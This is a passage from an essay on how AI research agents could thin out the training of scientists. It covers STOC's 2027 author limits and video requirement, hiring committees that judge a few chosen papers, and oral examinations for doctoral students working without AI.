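Jeannot doubts that institutions will pay. A doctoral student is a slow investment, but someone trained in their twenties may still be producing research and teaching others thirty years later. Supervisors also pass on things that are hard to write down, such as a feel for when a result is trustworthy. Computing hardware becomes obsolete in three to five years, so its owners want to use it as heavily as possible from the start. If an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, an institution may rationally hire fewer students and buy more computing power.

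The damage would be hard to see at first. Suppose a field has 300 scientists who can check an analysis by hand. Each works for 30 years, so ten retire each year and ten newcomers replace them. If the field starts training only five a year, it will still have 250 after ten years, and its agents will presumably be producing far more than before. After 30 years it will have 150. If the field then returns to training ten a year, it will take another 30 years to get back to 300.

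Jeannot gives no figures showing that this has begun. Figures on academic careers would also be hard to interpret. Among people with doctorates who published in computer science, for example, the share working in academia three years after graduating fell from about 61% to 47% between 2005 and 2020, before language-model agents could do a student's research.

The argument also treats students mainly as a source of labour. Governments fund doctoral places partly because companies and hospitals need trained people and universities need teachers. Cheaper research could even increase the demand for scientists, if each new finding raised questions that someone had to judge. And if good AI tutoring shortened training, a field could train as many people for less money. But these replies depend on somebody wanting the skills enough to pay for them, and a university that counts only papers would have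 little reason to do so.

### Asking authors to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test authors directly. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that AI now lets people produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field, and that they may be unable to answer basic questions about their own talks. For 2027, STOC therefore limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submissions under their authors' names, and requires a 20- to 30-minute video about each paper.

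The limit is easy to enforce but doesn't test whether an author understands the work. Even with the limit, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected. There would probably have been more without it, but nobody knows how many. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in AI or a related field.

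The video is a better test of whether an author understands the proof. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, but a listed human author has to give it and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, though they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Giving the talk should expose an author who cannot explain the proof coherently. An author who had rehearsed an AI-written script might still get through, because nobody can interrupt a recording to ask a question. Only one author has to speak, so the others may understand much less.

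In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal for hiring committees from a group of theory faculty. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. The limit of three would remove much of the reward for mass-producing papers. Huiberts points out in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that German and Dutch research funders already judge candidates on a few chosen publications, and that every hiring committee Huiberts has served on asked for three.

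A good interview can show whether a candidate can defend a paper, say what would happen if an assumption failed, and suggest what to try next, but not who had the ideas. A candidate could study three AI-written papers until they could answer any question about them, but they would then understand the papers, which is most of what the committee wants to know. The committee still wouldn't know whether the candidate could do the same for a paper they had not prepared.

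The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics (2026) bases norms for using AI in mathematics on the value of understanding, according to Heidari and Mohseni. It cannot be used to tell whether a particular mathematician understands a particular proof, but it may help a department justify spending time on finding out.

### Beginners without AI

Heidari and Mohseni's own advice comes closest to Bainbridge's hands-on shifts. Until they are competent, beginners would work without AI on the parts of research that build skill: choosing questions and methods, reading the core literature, carrying out the work, fixing their own errors and interpreting the results. Senior colleagues would decide when a student was ready, without requiring a fixed number of repetitions. The student could then use AI more, as long as each use passed the two-part test for delegation.

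It is hard to make people work without AI if nobody is watching. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% did. The researchers eventually switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A supervisor could monitor students in a similar way during a laboratory course, but could hardly keep it up for three years of doctoral work.

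Heidari and Mohseni therefore want doctoral programmes to test the skill rather than police AI use. Students would defend their methods orally, analyse data live in an examination, and criticise work they had not seen. This last test guards against the candidate who has prepared only three papers. In the kidney example, an examiner could give a student a new set of cells and ask which ones to discard and why.

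An examination of this kind shows what a student can do that day, but not whether they will still be able to do it after ten years of supervising agents. The Polish doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, so if AI did make them worse, no test for beginners would have detected it. Airlines deal with this by regularly sending experienced pilots back to the simulator, and a laboratory could similarly ask its senior scientists to occasionally repeat an analysis by hand.

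The examiners need the skill too, because if they have not cleaned a dataset themselves for years, they may accept a student's confident but wrong reason for throwing out 12,000 cells.
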